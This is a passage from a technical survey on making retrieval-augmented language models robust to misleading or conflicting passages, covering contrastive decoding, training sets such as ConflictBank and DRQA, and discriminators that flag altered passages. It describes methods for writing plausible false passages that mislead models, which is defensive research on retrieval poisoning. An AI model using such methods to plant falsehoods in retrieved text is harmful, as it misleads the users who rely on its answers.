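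The combined scores in that illustration are 3.0, 3.6 and 0.6, and no single value of β produces them in the formula above. They match a slightly different formula, $(1+\beta)s_e - \beta s_a$, with β = 0.8. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) gives this as the standard form of contrastive decoding on logits. "Pierre" scores highest under both formulas here, but the same β gives the amateur a different weight in each. At β = 0.5, the amateur counts half as much as the expert in the first formula and a third as much in the second. Someone repeating the experiment would need to know which formula the researchers used.

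### The plausibility cutoff

Subtraction can reward an unlikely token merely because the amateur gives it an even lower probability than the expert does. Li and colleagues give the example of "NetMessage" in a text about Barack Obama's birthplace. Their expert gave it a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and their amateur $8 \times 10^{-14}$, so it had the highest contrast of any token and would have been the next word. Subtraction can also fail to reward an obviously correct token. After the first part of "unicorn", both models gave the ending a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was close to zero.

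They dealt with both problems by considering only tokens that the expert finds plausible. With $p_e$ for the expert's probability, a token $v$ has to satisfy

$$p_e(v) \ge \gamma \max_w p_e(w)$$

Li and colleagues set the threshold $\gamma$ to 0.1, so a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the expert's most likely token. If the most likely token has a probability above about 91%, no other token can qualify and the contrast has no effect. In the worked example, List is about 22% as probable as Agostini, so it would qualify. A threshold of 0.25 would exclude List and keep Aspect.

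Jin and colleagues include no cutoff in their formulas or their list of settings, which could matter even at their moderate β. Suppose the true answer is John Clarke and a misleading passage supports John Clauser, so both models favor "John" as the first word. Let each give "John" a logit of 4.0, and let "Pierre" have 1.0 from the expert and −3.0 from the amateur. With β at 0.5, "John" scores 2.0 and "Pierre" scores 2.5, so the system begins with "Pierre" even though the expert gave it one-twentieth the probability of "John". A cutoff of 0.1 would have excluded "Pierre".

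A similar risk arises in the middle of a name. Once the answer contains "Pierre", the amateur will probably continue with "Agostini" because the passage does, and the subtraction then lowers the correct surname's score. Such errors have fewer chances to occur in short answers, which may be why CD² worked without a cutoff. It is unknown how much a cutoff would have improved it. When Guo and colleagues removed the cutoff from their own method, its average on TruthfulQA fell from 53.2 to 51.7, a loss of more than half its advantage over the earlier method.

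### The contrast with stored knowledge

For conflicts between passages and stored knowledge, Jin and colleagues use

$$y_t = \arg\max\big(s_e(y_t \mid d, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, s_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The new term $s_i$ is the logit from stored knowledge, computed without the passages in the input. In the tests of this formula, $s_e$ came from the ordinary LLaMA2 7B with the passages in its input. The name "expert" is a little misleading, since this model had no special training.

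In their illustration, "Benjamin" scores 3.2 without passages and 2.6 with them, while "Pierre" rises from −0.9 to 2.3. The passages move the model a long way toward the right answer, "Pierre", but "Benjamin" still scores higher. With α at 0.5, the contrast gives "Benjamin" 1.0 and "Pierre" 2.75. It also raises "Alain" from 1.4 to 2.15, because the model without passages gave that name a very low score. The contrast favours any answer that the passages have made more likely, including the one the misleading passage supports, so handling conflict among passages requires a trained amateur.

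The formula is a variant of context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023. They used $(1+\alpha)$ times the logit with the passage minus $\alpha$ times the logit without it. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, uses questions whose documents have the correct name replaced by a random one. An answer counted as right if it gave the replacement, so the score measures faithfulness to the context rather than correctness. Their method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%.

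Jin and colleagues tested their version only on questions that LLaMA2 7B had answered wrongly from stored knowledge, where moving away from the stored answer can do little harm. When the stored answer is right and the passage is false, the same subtraction pushes the model further toward the wrong answer. For example, if the right token leads the wrong one by 2.0 without passages and trails it by 1.0 with a false passage, subtracting half of the original lead leaves it trailing by 2.0.

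Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested both situations with 400 questions each. They first established what each model knew, then supplied either a sound passage or one with the correct name replaced. They ran context-aware decoding with α set to 1, which chooses the same token as Jin and colleagues' formula with α set to 0.5, because doubling every score doesn't change which is highest. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, first with ordinary decoding and then with the contrast.

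| Model | Stored answer wrong, passage right | Stored answer right, passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.50 → 21.75 | 4.50 → 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.25 → 70.50 | 5.25 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.50 → 25.75 | 1.00 → 0.25 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.50 → 66.00 | 1.75 → 0.50 |

The right-hand column confirms the worry, although the models already resisted false passages so little that the contrast could lower their scores by only a few points. The losses in the middle column are more surprising, because the method was designed for this situation. Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to the subtraction, which they say distorts tokens unrelated to the conflict. Llama3-8B kept writing after the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and gave "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming, and Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of web pages. Exact matching marks an answer wrong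 for any extra or missing word, whereas recall, the main measure in the 2024 paper, ignores extra words. This probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results.

They also tried subtracting in some cases and blending in others. If the model's top token is more probable with the passage than without it, the method amplifies the passage's effect. Otherwise, it shifts the output back toward the model's stored knowledge. When the passage was false, exact matches rose to between 15.75% and 33.25%, with little or no loss elsewhere for most of the models. The models still failed on false passages at least two-thirds of the time because the rule relies on confidence alone, and a persuasive falsehood can make a model confident.

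### How much the tuning and the decoding contributed

Jin and colleagues report average recall gains of 2.35 percentage points on Natural Questions and 2.41 on TriviaQA. Each figure is the average of two separate experiments. In one, the contrast with stored knowledge raised the untuned model's recall by 2.05 points on Natural Questions and 2.70 on TriviaQA. In the other, the contrast between expert and amateur raised the recall of a model already tuned on conflicting evidence by 2.65 and 2.12 points. The averages therefore exclude the effect of the tuning itself.

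The table shows the whole sequence for conflicts among passages. All results are for LLaMA2 7B. "Overlap" is the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the misleading passages, so lower is better.

| Procedure | Natural Questions, recall | Natural Questions, overlap | TriviaQA, recall | TriviaQA, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 44.88 | – | 70.14 | – |
| Passages, no tuning | 42.59 | 66.43 | 60.87 | 54.14 |
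| Tuned on the original training set | 55.50 | 55.36 | 71.54 | 45.81 |
| Tuned on the conflict-enhanced training set | 69.77 | 40.04 | 81.81 | 32.74 |
| Expert minus amateur, β = 0.5 | 72.42 | 39.62 | 83.93 | 31.60 |

On Natural Questions, the full method raised recall by 29.83 points over the untuned model. Ordinary tuning added 12.91 points, which may largely reflect practice at answering questions from passages. Putting conflicts into the training examples added 14.27, and contrasting with the amateur model during decoding added the last 2.65. On TriviaQA, the same three steps added 10.67, 10.27 and 2.12 points. The decoding step thus accounted for about 9% of the total gain on each dataset, and the conflicts in the training data accounted for nearly half.

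The amateur is meant to steer the answer away from misleading passages, but it changed the overlap figures only slightly. On Natural Questions, tuning on conflicts had lowered the overlap by about 15 points compared with ordinary tuning, and contrasting with the amateur lowered it by another 0.42 points. The contrast did more to increase agreement with truthful passages, which rose from 83.06% to 85.15%.

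Even this division assumes that the expert alone would perform like the model tuned on conflicts. The two had the same kind of training data, but the expert was also instructed to answer correctly. Jin and colleagues give no result for the expert without the amateur, so some of the last step might come from the instruction's wording.

The small size of the tests is another reason to be cautious about the smaller gains, and the researchers give no margins of error. Their exact-match percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions if the Natural Questions test had 784 questions and the TriviaQA test had 697. If so, the contrast with the amateur produced 21 more exact answers on Natural Questions and 25 more on TriviaQA. The same calculation suggests that the contrast with stored knowledge was tested on 542 and 290 questions, and that it produced three more exact answers on each dataset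 with α at 0.5. With α at 0.7, it produced one more on Natural Questions and three fewer on TriviaQA. The gains from tuning are far too large for the size of the tests to cast doubt on them.

The TriviaQA results are somewhat encouraging about transfer, because all the training questions came from Natural Questions. But ChatGPT wrote the misleading passages for both tests as well as for the training set, so only the questions were unfamiliar.

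*REAL* (2026) later reported that contrast added little to tuned models answering questions about images. Context-aware decoding left a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score on one benchmark at 38.7 and moved its score on another from 38.1 to 38.0. A tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a little on both. Context-aware decoding contrasts the model's output with its stored knowledge, so these results don't directly test contrast with a trained amateur. A more elaborate decoding rule raised the first Qwen score to 44.1, which suggests that the weakness lay in simple subtraction and that decoding can still help after tuning.

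### Running cost and untested questions

Contrastive decoding runs two models for every token, which doubles the computation, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Li and colleagues kept the extra computation small by using an amateur with about a hundredth of the expert's parameters. In CD² the amateur is as large as the expert, and both have to process all ten passages. The contrast with stored knowledge takes less computation because its second run processes only the question.

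Using two models need not double memory use, because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. A system could hold one copy of LLaMA2 7B and two small sets of added matrices. Jin and colleagues don't report memory use or running times. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (2024) avoids loading a second model through other techniques, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. That method was aimed at reasoning tasks, and a randomly weakened model wouldn't necessarily follow the misleading passage, which is the mistake that matters here.

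CD² also requires the logits for every candidate token, so it cannot run on a commercial model that returns only text. Jin and colleagues leave this as an open problem. A model tuned on conflicting evidence does not need these logits once training is over. The tuned model alone gives most of the benefit and takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model.

The researchers tested only LLaMA2 7B and reported results for the expert and amateur at a single value of β. They did not compare their trained amateur with an untrained model that was only told to answer incorrectly, so it is unclear whether the amateur needed training. They also did not combine the two contrasts, although the Nobel example contains both a wrong stored answer and a misleading passage. The tests did not include questions that require several facts.

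They also report no test of general ability, and no results for the tuned models when every relevant passage is truthful. A model trained on examples that always contain a false passage may reject sound evidence when no passage is false.

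## Building training data that contains conflicting evidence

Training on examples with conflicting evidence improved Jin and colleagues' model about five times as much as contrasting it with an amateur model did. Repeating that result requires thousands of questions paired with conflicting passages, and the method used to produce them affects what the model learns.

The builder starts with questions that have known answers and records how the model answers them without any passages. Next, the builder invents a wrong answer, writes a passage that supports it and checks the passage. The builder then mixes this misleading passage with truthful and irrelevant ones and writes the response the model should give.

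### Questions and stored answers

Questions are easiest to use when they have one short answer that a program can replace. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) kept only questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. This excludes questions about causes or advice, for which it is harder to define a false passage.

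Even questions with short answers can be ambiguous. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, had Llama-3-70B invent alternative answers to questions and write passages supporting them. Three people then judged whether the passages in each of 200 pairs conflicted. The automatic labels matched the majority view for 92% of the pairs, and most of the errors came from ambiguous questions. "Who was the president of the United States?" has dozens of correct answers, depending on the date, so a passage meant to be false may be true, and training on it teaches the model to reject a correct answer.

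The builder records the model's stored answers by asking it each question without passages, as Jin and colleagues did in their tests. The model can produce the desired response from memory when its stored answer is right and the passage is false, but it has to use the passage when its stored answer is wrong and the passage is true. Training on only the first kind of example would reward ignoring the passages, which is how Goyal and colleagues explain why models rely less on context as ordinary instruction tuning proceeds. If the set contained only the second kind, the model would be rewarded for accepting any passage, true or false. Stored answers differ between models, so a builder who changes models has to record them again.

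### Three ways to write a false passage

The oldest of the three methods is entity substitution, which replaces every mention of the answer in a real passage with another name. Longpre and colleagues replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. They tried several rules for choosing the new name and had people rate 80 to 100 passages for each rule. The table shows the substitutes for one question, "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?"

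| Rule for the replacement | Example | Rated fluent |
|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% |
| Another name for the same answer | Simon Peter | 86% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | 98% |
| Same type, drawn from the dataset's other answers | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16% |

The raters also marked the words that answered the question. For the three rules that kept the type of answer, they marked the substitute in 80% to 87% of passages, compared with 91% for the original answers in the original passages. The fluency rating measures only whether the new words fit the grammar, so a fluent passage can still be absurd, such as the one that says "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile".

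When a swapped-in answer makes a passage ungrammatical, the model can learn to spot false passages by their grammar. Suppose half the passages in a training set are originals and half contain an answer of the wrong type. Based on the fluency ratings, rejecting every ungrammatical passage would catch 84% of the false ones and wrongly reject only 2% of the originals. Training strengthens whatever features predict the desired response, and grammar can be judged without knowing the subject. The rule would fail on a planted passage written with ordinary care. Swapping in an answer of the same type weakens the grammatical clue, but the new answer can still contradict the rest of the passage, as in the altered Eliot biography.

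The language model in the 2021 study, T5 trained on Natural Questions, already responded to such clues. When text replaced a number or date, T5 gave its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. Longpre and colleagues suggest that models may therefore have some protection against obviously false answers. This protection would do little against plausible false answers.

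They also trained T5 on passages in which the answer had been replaced with another of the same type, using the replacement as the desired response. On news questions unlike its training data, the share of conflicts in which T5 kept the original answer fell from 9.3% to 0.6%. Accuracy on the unaltered news questions rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. This training taught context faithfulness, which suited a model that relied too much on memory. Pairing the same false passages with the true answers would instead train a model to favor its memory over the passage.

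A second method is a minimal edit, in which a language model changes only what is needed to make the passage support another answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the edit changes the winner of *Britain's Next Top Model* in 2016 from Samantha Fox to Chloe Keenan but keeps the detail that the winner beat 13 other contestants. The two versions share their style and nearly all their wording, so a reader can't use either to tell which version is false.

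Shared wording makes a conflict easier to notice. GPT-4 recognised 79.6% of conflicts between a passage and its edited copy, compared with 68.5% between passages written separately. Training only on edited copies would give a model few examples of conflicts between differently worded texts.

Edited pairs can also remove the clues needed to tell which passage is correct. If two passages differ only in a name and the model has no stored answer, the input provides no basis for choosing between them. Training can then reduce the loss only by making the model memorise the answer. An example meant to teach judgement needs some legitimate clue, such as a date, a source or independent confirmation.

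The third method, which Jin and colleagues used, is to have a language model write the whole passage. This avoids the contradictions left by a swap, but the model may refuse to write a falsehood or include the truth by mistake.

### ConflictBank

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the third method to build a collection of 7,453,853 passages, each paired with the claim it supports, and 553,117 question-answer pairs. They built it to test models and study conflicts in training text, but the same method would also work for instruction tuning.

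They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, using its 100 most common relations. One fact was that the actress Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award. They replaced the award with another, the Hugo Award for science fiction, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write passages in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. The collection has three kinds of conflict:

- **Misinformation.** A news report announces that the actress has won a Hugo for her first novel.
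- **Change over time.** A passage gives the date of the award as 20 April 2033.
- **Ambiguous meaning.** The passage describes an American writer who is also called Anne Hathaway.

The same model wrote the truthful passages too. This removes the difference in authorship that Jin and colleagues' data had.

The misinformation examples suit training best. A date in 2033 is easy to spot, so a model could learn to reject future dates without learning to recognise outdated text. In the ambiguous examples, both passages can be true because they concern different people, so training on a single answer would teach the model to ignore one of them. A better response would give both answers or ask which person the user means. *Who's Who* (2024) draws this kind of conflict from real Wikipedia articles about people and things that share a name, and records a separate set of answers for each.

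Three filters removed faulty passages from ConflictBank. The table shows how many remained after each one.

| Stage | Truthful | Misinformation | Change over time | Ambiguous meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 |
| Refusals removed | 2,687,972 | 2,601,469 | 2,535,547 | 2,657,879 |
| Support confirmed | 1,991,218 | 1,878,340 | 1,650,026 | 1,934,269 |
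| Conflict confirmed | 553,117 | 553,117 | 553,117 | 553,117 |

The first filter removed passages containing phrases such as "I apologize", which indicated that the model had refused to write them. The second used a natural language inference model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. It discarded between 26% and 35% of the remaining passages because they did not clearly support their claims. The third, also a classifier, compared each false passage with the truthful one and dropped pairs that did not conflict. It was correct in over 95% of the 200 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

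Only 19% of the original claims still had all four passages at the end. The 7.45 million passages were counted before the conflict check, so anyone who trains on them would have to run that check separately.

Five volunteers reviewed a sample of 200 examples and found one doubtful case, in which a passage gave a false employer for a professor, Daniel Rousse, but also mentioned his real one. The filters tested only whether a truthful passage supported its claim, not whether its other details were true.

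Su and colleagues also continued the pretraining of models on a mixture of truthful and false passages, training them to predict every token of both. When a third of the data was false, Mistral-7B's rate of correct answers without evidence fell by 37.6%. The models still answered as before when given the truthful passage, so the damage was to their stored knowledge. This supports the usual practice of excluding the passages from the loss in instruction tuning.

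### Checking a false passage

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out a more explicit standard for a false passage. Their test set, DRQA, asks about 568 invented company facts, such as how much a grocer reduced its food waste. If the correct figure is 8%, the false document might give 15%. A language model checks each false document against three criteria:

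- **Distinct.** The claimed answer must differ in fact from the correct one. Without this check, a paraphrase such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter" could count as a falsehood.
- **Plausible.** An uninformed reader must find the claim credible. This excludes absurdities like the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven.
- **Not labelled as false.** The document must not identify its claim as wrong or invented, because a model could learn to look for the disclaimer.

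The instructions to the judging model list all three criteria but mistakenly allow a document to pass if it meets only the first two, so a document that admits its claim is false could be included. Documents in a training set should meet all three.

The rubric for false documents also has no criterion for whether the text supports the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues tested this by first using an inference classifier to check that the answer followed from the question and the passage, then requiring a language model to work out the intended answer from them. A builder could run these checks alongside the rubric.

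DRQA's false documents would still be risky as training data. To make them realistic, the researchers asked for phrases such as "if I remember correctly" in emails and "preliminary findings" in reports. A model trained on many such documents might learn to treat cautious wording as a sign that a document is false, even when it is accurate. This isn't a problem in a test set, because the model doesn't learn from it.

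Their outdated documents are a better pattern for training data. Each is dated six months to three years before the correct document and states the old figure in the present tense, as if it were current. The prompt used to generate them forbids words such as "archived", so the date is meant to be the only sign that a document is old. A model has to compare the dates, as it would with the two Nobel announcements.

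Builders can avoid synthetic text by collecting real disagreements, but this costs more. *DRAGged into Conflicts* retrieved the top ten Google results for each question and had people label the type of conflict. Human labelling was necessary because a question that is likely to produce conflicting results does not always do so. The annotators read longer segments of the web pages because Google's short snippets often left out context needed to resolve a conflict.

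### Training on harder passages

Passages that mislead a model should be more useful in training than those it would have ignored anyway. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, tested this idea with passages that did not contain the right answer. They showed a model one passage and told it to answer from that passage or reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of passage $p$ on question $q$ is

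$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A score near 1 means the model almost always tries to answer from a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Adding a passage that scored above 0.8 to a truthful one lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 80.6% to 73.9%. A passage that scored below 0.2 lowered it only to 80.1%.

To get distracting passages, the researchers took the highest-ranked irrelevant search results, before and after a second program reordered them. They also subtracted the answer's vector from the question's vector to find passages on the right subject that avoided the answer. Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages that discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical case, denied a wrong answer or offered one tentatively. The reordered search results were the best single source, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting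 passage.

They then built three training sets from 800 Natural Questions items, each with five shuffled passages. The first set used the top search results, and the second used the top results after reordering. In the third, half the examples had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting passages and no relevant one. The desired response was always the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for Llama-3.2-3B and then for Llama-3.1-8B.

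| Test questions | No fine-tuning | Search results | Reordered results | Distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.9 / 40.3 | 40.7 / 46.9 | 39.7 / 47.0 | 42.8 / 49.4 |
| PopQA | 35.9 / 39.3 | 40.1 / 49.5 | 39.1 / 51.2 | 43.2 / 50.4 |
| TriviaQA | 67.8 / 73.5 | 67.6 / 78.7 | 64.7 / 79.4 | 74.5 / 82.0 |
| WebQuestions | 41.9 / 40.6 | 42.1 / 48.0 | 41.3 / 48.6 | 49.7 / 51.0 |

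Training on distracting passages gave the best result in seven of the eight comparisons, and the difference in the eighth was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came on questions for which no passage contained the answer. On such questions from Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% after training on distracting passages and 21.0% after training on search results. When a relevant passage was present, training on distracting passages gave a slightly lower score, 59.8% compared with 62.4%.

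Part of the gain may come from the share of training examples that lacked a relevant passage. The test accuracies imply that about 31% of the ordinary and reordered Natural Questions search results lacked one. If the training questions were similar, the model trained on distracting passages was trained considerably more often to answer from memory, because half its examples lacked a relevant passage. A fairer comparison would keep this share the same in all three training sets.

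The experiment also doesn't test passages that state a wrong answer as fact. Most of the distracting passages are irrelevant, and those that mention a wrong answer deny it, hedge it or treat it as hypothetical. Hard examples would probably help with passages that assert wrong answers too, but these results don't show that.

Difficulty also depends on the model. One passage about a Willie Nelson song scored 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Amiraz and colleagues argue that distraction is largely a property of the passage, because different models rank passages similarly, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.76. But the models still disagree enough that anyone building a dataset should measure difficulty on the model they plan to train.

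### Proportions, order and pairing

Even good passages can teach the model a shortcut if the way they are combined predicts the answer. If truthful passages outnumber false ones in every example, the model can succeed by counting. The proportions should therefore vary, with false passages in the majority in some examples and every relevant passage truthful in others.

The order of the passages needs the same care. When Su and colleagues put the false passage last, nearest the question, Llama2-7B favoured the original answer in 56.44% of cases and Llama2-70B in 38.97%. Shuffling the passages prevents training from strengthening a model's preference for one position.

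Pairing means using the same question with different evidence. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how it affects a related skill, which is answering when the context contains enough information and saying "I don't know" when it doesn't. They used two groups of datasets, one with questions that needed several facts and one with questions that needed a single fact. In the mismatched training sets, all the sufficient contexts came from one group and all the insufficient ones from the other. In the paired set, every question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient context.

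The Llama-3.1-8B results show how badly mismatched data can mislead a model. "Unsupported" is the percentage of insufficient contexts for which the model answered, and "refused" is the percentage of sufficient contexts for which it declined to answer.

| Training data | Several facts, unsupported | Several facts, refused | Single fact, unsupported | Single fact, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.60 | 6.50 | 45.41 | 6.04 |
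| Sufficient: several facts; insufficient: single fact | 63.40 | 2.60 | 1.44 | 61.68 |
| Sufficient: single fact; insufficient: several facts | 3.30 | 95.60 | 83.20 | 1.05 |
| Both contexts for every question | 18.10 | 10.60 | 13.65 | 7.74 |

With mismatched data, the model largely learned to recognise the kind of question, so reversing the sources reversed its behaviour. Pairing removed this shortcut because the question no longer predicted whether an answer was possible. Similarly, if all the questions about companies come with false evidence and all the questions about history come with sound evidence, a model can learn to distrust company reports in general.

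Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of training examples with sufficient context from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25 points. At 0%, no model could both answer correctly and refuse appropriately on the same question. At 100%, both Llama models answered every question whose context was insufficient. All three models did best near an even split.

An even split may not be right for training a model to judge evidence. The study scored a pair as correct only if the model handled both contexts properly, which favours an even split. In a service whose search results are nearly always sound, false alarms may do more harm than rare falsehoods, so a larger share of sound examples might work better. The study also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the answers it produces, rather than ordinary instruction tuning. It gave a refusal with sufficient context a lower reward than a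 wrong answer, and different rewards could change the best proportion.

The insufficient contexts for the single-fact questions were also imperfect. Another model rewrote the passages to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students who checked 1,000 rewrites for the test set kept 762. Nobody checked the training rewrites by hand. If their quality was similar, nearly a quarter were faulty, and some probably trained the model to say "I don't know" when the passage still contained the answer. Even so, pairing produced large gains.

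### A complete training example

The question "What movie has the song on the road again?", from Amiraz and colleagues, shows how the steps fit together. The correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. Suppose the model to be trained gives that answer without any passages. The builder then records the model's stored answer as right.

The wrong answer is *Smokey and the Bandit II*, another film from 1980. In the original experiment, Claude wrote a passage that named this film but called the connection a misconception. Falcon-3-3B still answered with this film, even though its input also contained the truthful passage. That disclaimer would fail the third criterion of the DRQA rubric, so the false passage below leaves it out. All four passages were written for this illustration, in a similar style and length.

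| Part | Text | Label (not shown to the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the question using the evidence. Some of the evidence may be wrong. | – |
| Evidence 1 | The makers of *Smokey and the Bandit II* wanted a song about life on tour. Willie Nelson wrote "On the Road Again" for the film's opening. | Misleading |
| Evidence 2 | "Always on My Mind" is among Willie Nelson's best-known recordings. Other singers had recorded it before him. | Irrelevant |
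| Evidence 3 | The executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* asked Willie Nelson for a song. He wrote "On the Road Again", a country number one in 1980. | Truthful |
| Evidence 4 | Willie Nelson plays a touring singer in *Honeysuckle Rose*. "On the Road Again", from its soundtrack, won him a Grammy. | Truthful |
| Question | What movie has the song on the road again? | – |
| Desired response | *Honeysuckle Rose* | – |

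The false passage meets all three criteria and clearly supports its answer. The model's stored answer and the agreement between passages 3 and 4 are both legitimate reasons to reject the false passage.

This example alone would reward following the majority, so the builder adds other versions of the same question.

| Relevant passages | What the version practises | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
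| Two truthful | Accepting sound evidence | *Honeysuckle Rose* |
| Two truthful, one misleading | Recognising the better-supported answer | *Honeysuckle Rose* |
| One truthful, two misleading | Resisting a false majority | *Honeysuckle Rose* |
| One misleading | Keeping a correct stored answer | *Honeysuckle Rose* |

The last response is appropriate only because the model already knew the film. A model that didn't know it would have no basis for the answer, and training on this response would make it memorise a title or guess against the evidence. Amiraz and colleagues asked for the correct answer even when no passage contained it, while Zhang and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" and treated answers from memory as errors. A builder who has recorded which answers the model has stored can use the correct answer as the target for facts the model knows and "I don't know" for the rest.

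## Training a model to judge passages by their content

In the training example about "On the Road Again", the labels on the passages are visible to the builder but not to the model, which learns only from the desired answer. Several groups have trained models to judge the passages as well. The model may classify each passage internally, state a verdict on it, or write out its reasons before answering. It must judge from the text and its stored knowledge, because it isn't given a reliability label.

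### A hidden classification

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) added a small classifier, called a discriminator, to the question-answering model Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). FiD's encoder turns each passage, joined to the question, into vectors, and its decoder reads the vectors of all the passages together and writes the answer. The discriminator is a single layer that takes one passage's vectors and estimates the probability that someone has altered the passage.

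The researchers trained all three components together on Natural Questions, with another name of the same type in place of the correct answer in some passages. They added three penalties:

$$L = L_{qa} + L_{bce} + L_{contra}$$

$L_{qa}$ is the usual penalty on the correct answer. $L_{bce}$ penalises wrong classifications. Let $p_m$ be the discriminator's probability that passage $m$ is altered, and let $t_m$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. For $M$ passages,

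$$L_{bce} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[t_m \log p_m + (1-t_m)\log(1-p_m)\big]$$

Original passages outnumber altered ones, so a classifier can keep this penalty fairly low by calling nearly everything sound. The last term counters that by comparing the passages for one question with each other:

$$L_{contra} = -\log \frac{\sum_{m\,\text{altered}} e^{p_m}}{\sum_{\text{all } m} e^{p_m}}$$

When one of five passages is altered, $L_{contra}$ is 1.61 if the model gives all five the same probability. It falls to 0.90 if the model gives the altered passage a probability of 1 and the others 0.

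Training the discriminator changes the encoder, and the decoder uses the encoder's vectors. The discriminator's judgement can therefore influence the answer without appearing in it, even though the decoder never receives the classification itself.

Hong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) without fine-tuning. They warned it that some passages might be altered and asked it to list those, then answer from the rest. In another version, they put the FiD discriminator's classifications into the prompt instead. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on the Natural Questions test set, by the share of passages altered.

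| Model | Procedure | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | Passages only | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD | Trained with the discriminator | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Passages only | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Own classification first | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | FiD's classification in the prompt | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

The discriminator raised FiD's score by 4 to 6 points when some passages were altered and barely lowered it when none were. GPT-3.5's own classifications did not clearly help. They added 1.2 points on average here but subtracted 1.9 on a smaller set of 256 questions. FiD's classifications added 3.8 points on average, but they added 3.1 even when no passage was altered, so some of that gain must come from something other than detecting altered passages.

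When 35% of passages were altered, GPT-3.5 did worse with passages than without them under every procedure. From stored knowledge alone, it answered 36.8% of the questions correctly. The *Discern and Answer* poster concludes that relying only on stored knowledge is better when the documents are severely contaminated. The contamination was also heavier than 35% suggests, because only passages that contain the answer can have it replaced. In one sample, 146 of 320 passages contained it. If that share is typical, altering 35% of all passages means altering about three-quarters of those that contained the answer.

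The two models classified passages differently on a second test set, MacNoise. GPT-4 wrote the false passages in MacNoise, while the discriminator had trained on passages from GPT-3.5-turbo. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were altered, and recall is the share of altered passages that the model flagged.

| Passages altered | FiD precision | FiD recall | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-3.5 recall |
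|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97.58 | 63.35 | 17.72 | 50.89 |
| 25% | 96.57 | 63.14 | 26.13 | 49.94 |
| 35% | 96.32 | 69.32 | 37.94 | 50.91 |

GPT-3.5 was hardly better than chance. Its precision stayed close to the share of altered passages, which is what random flagging would give. Judging by the figures, it flagged about half of the altered passages and 42% to 47% of the sound ones. FiD's discriminator flagged fewer than 2% of the sound passages but missed about a third of the altered ones.

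Prompting also has limits with small models newer than GPT-3.5. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested untuned models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters that could decline to answer. In all 30 combinations of model, dataset and prompting policy, the models declined far less often when the evidence was misleading than when it was missing. Having the models check for conflicts caught more misleading passages but substantially lowered performance on answerable questions.

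Models may contain useful information that prompting doesn't reveal. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations (the internal numbers a model computes) of one hidden layer in each of 16 models. The classifier labels the evidence as a whole as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. Unlike Hong's discriminator, it leaves the main model unchanged, and it doesn't identify which passage is false.

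### A stated verdict on each passage

*RbFT* (Robust Fine-Tuning; Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state their verdicts in words. The training has two tasks. In defects detection, the model reads a question and five passages and labels each passage as helpful, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or containing incorrect information. In utility extraction, the model reads a similar set of passages and gives only the correct answer.

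The researchers drew 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA and kept a tenth of them for validation. They took relevant-looking but unhelpful passages from below rank 50 in the search results and unrelated passages from anywhere in Wikipedia. To create the counterfactual passages, they had Llama-3.2-3B choose a wrong answer and rewrite the retrieved text to support it.

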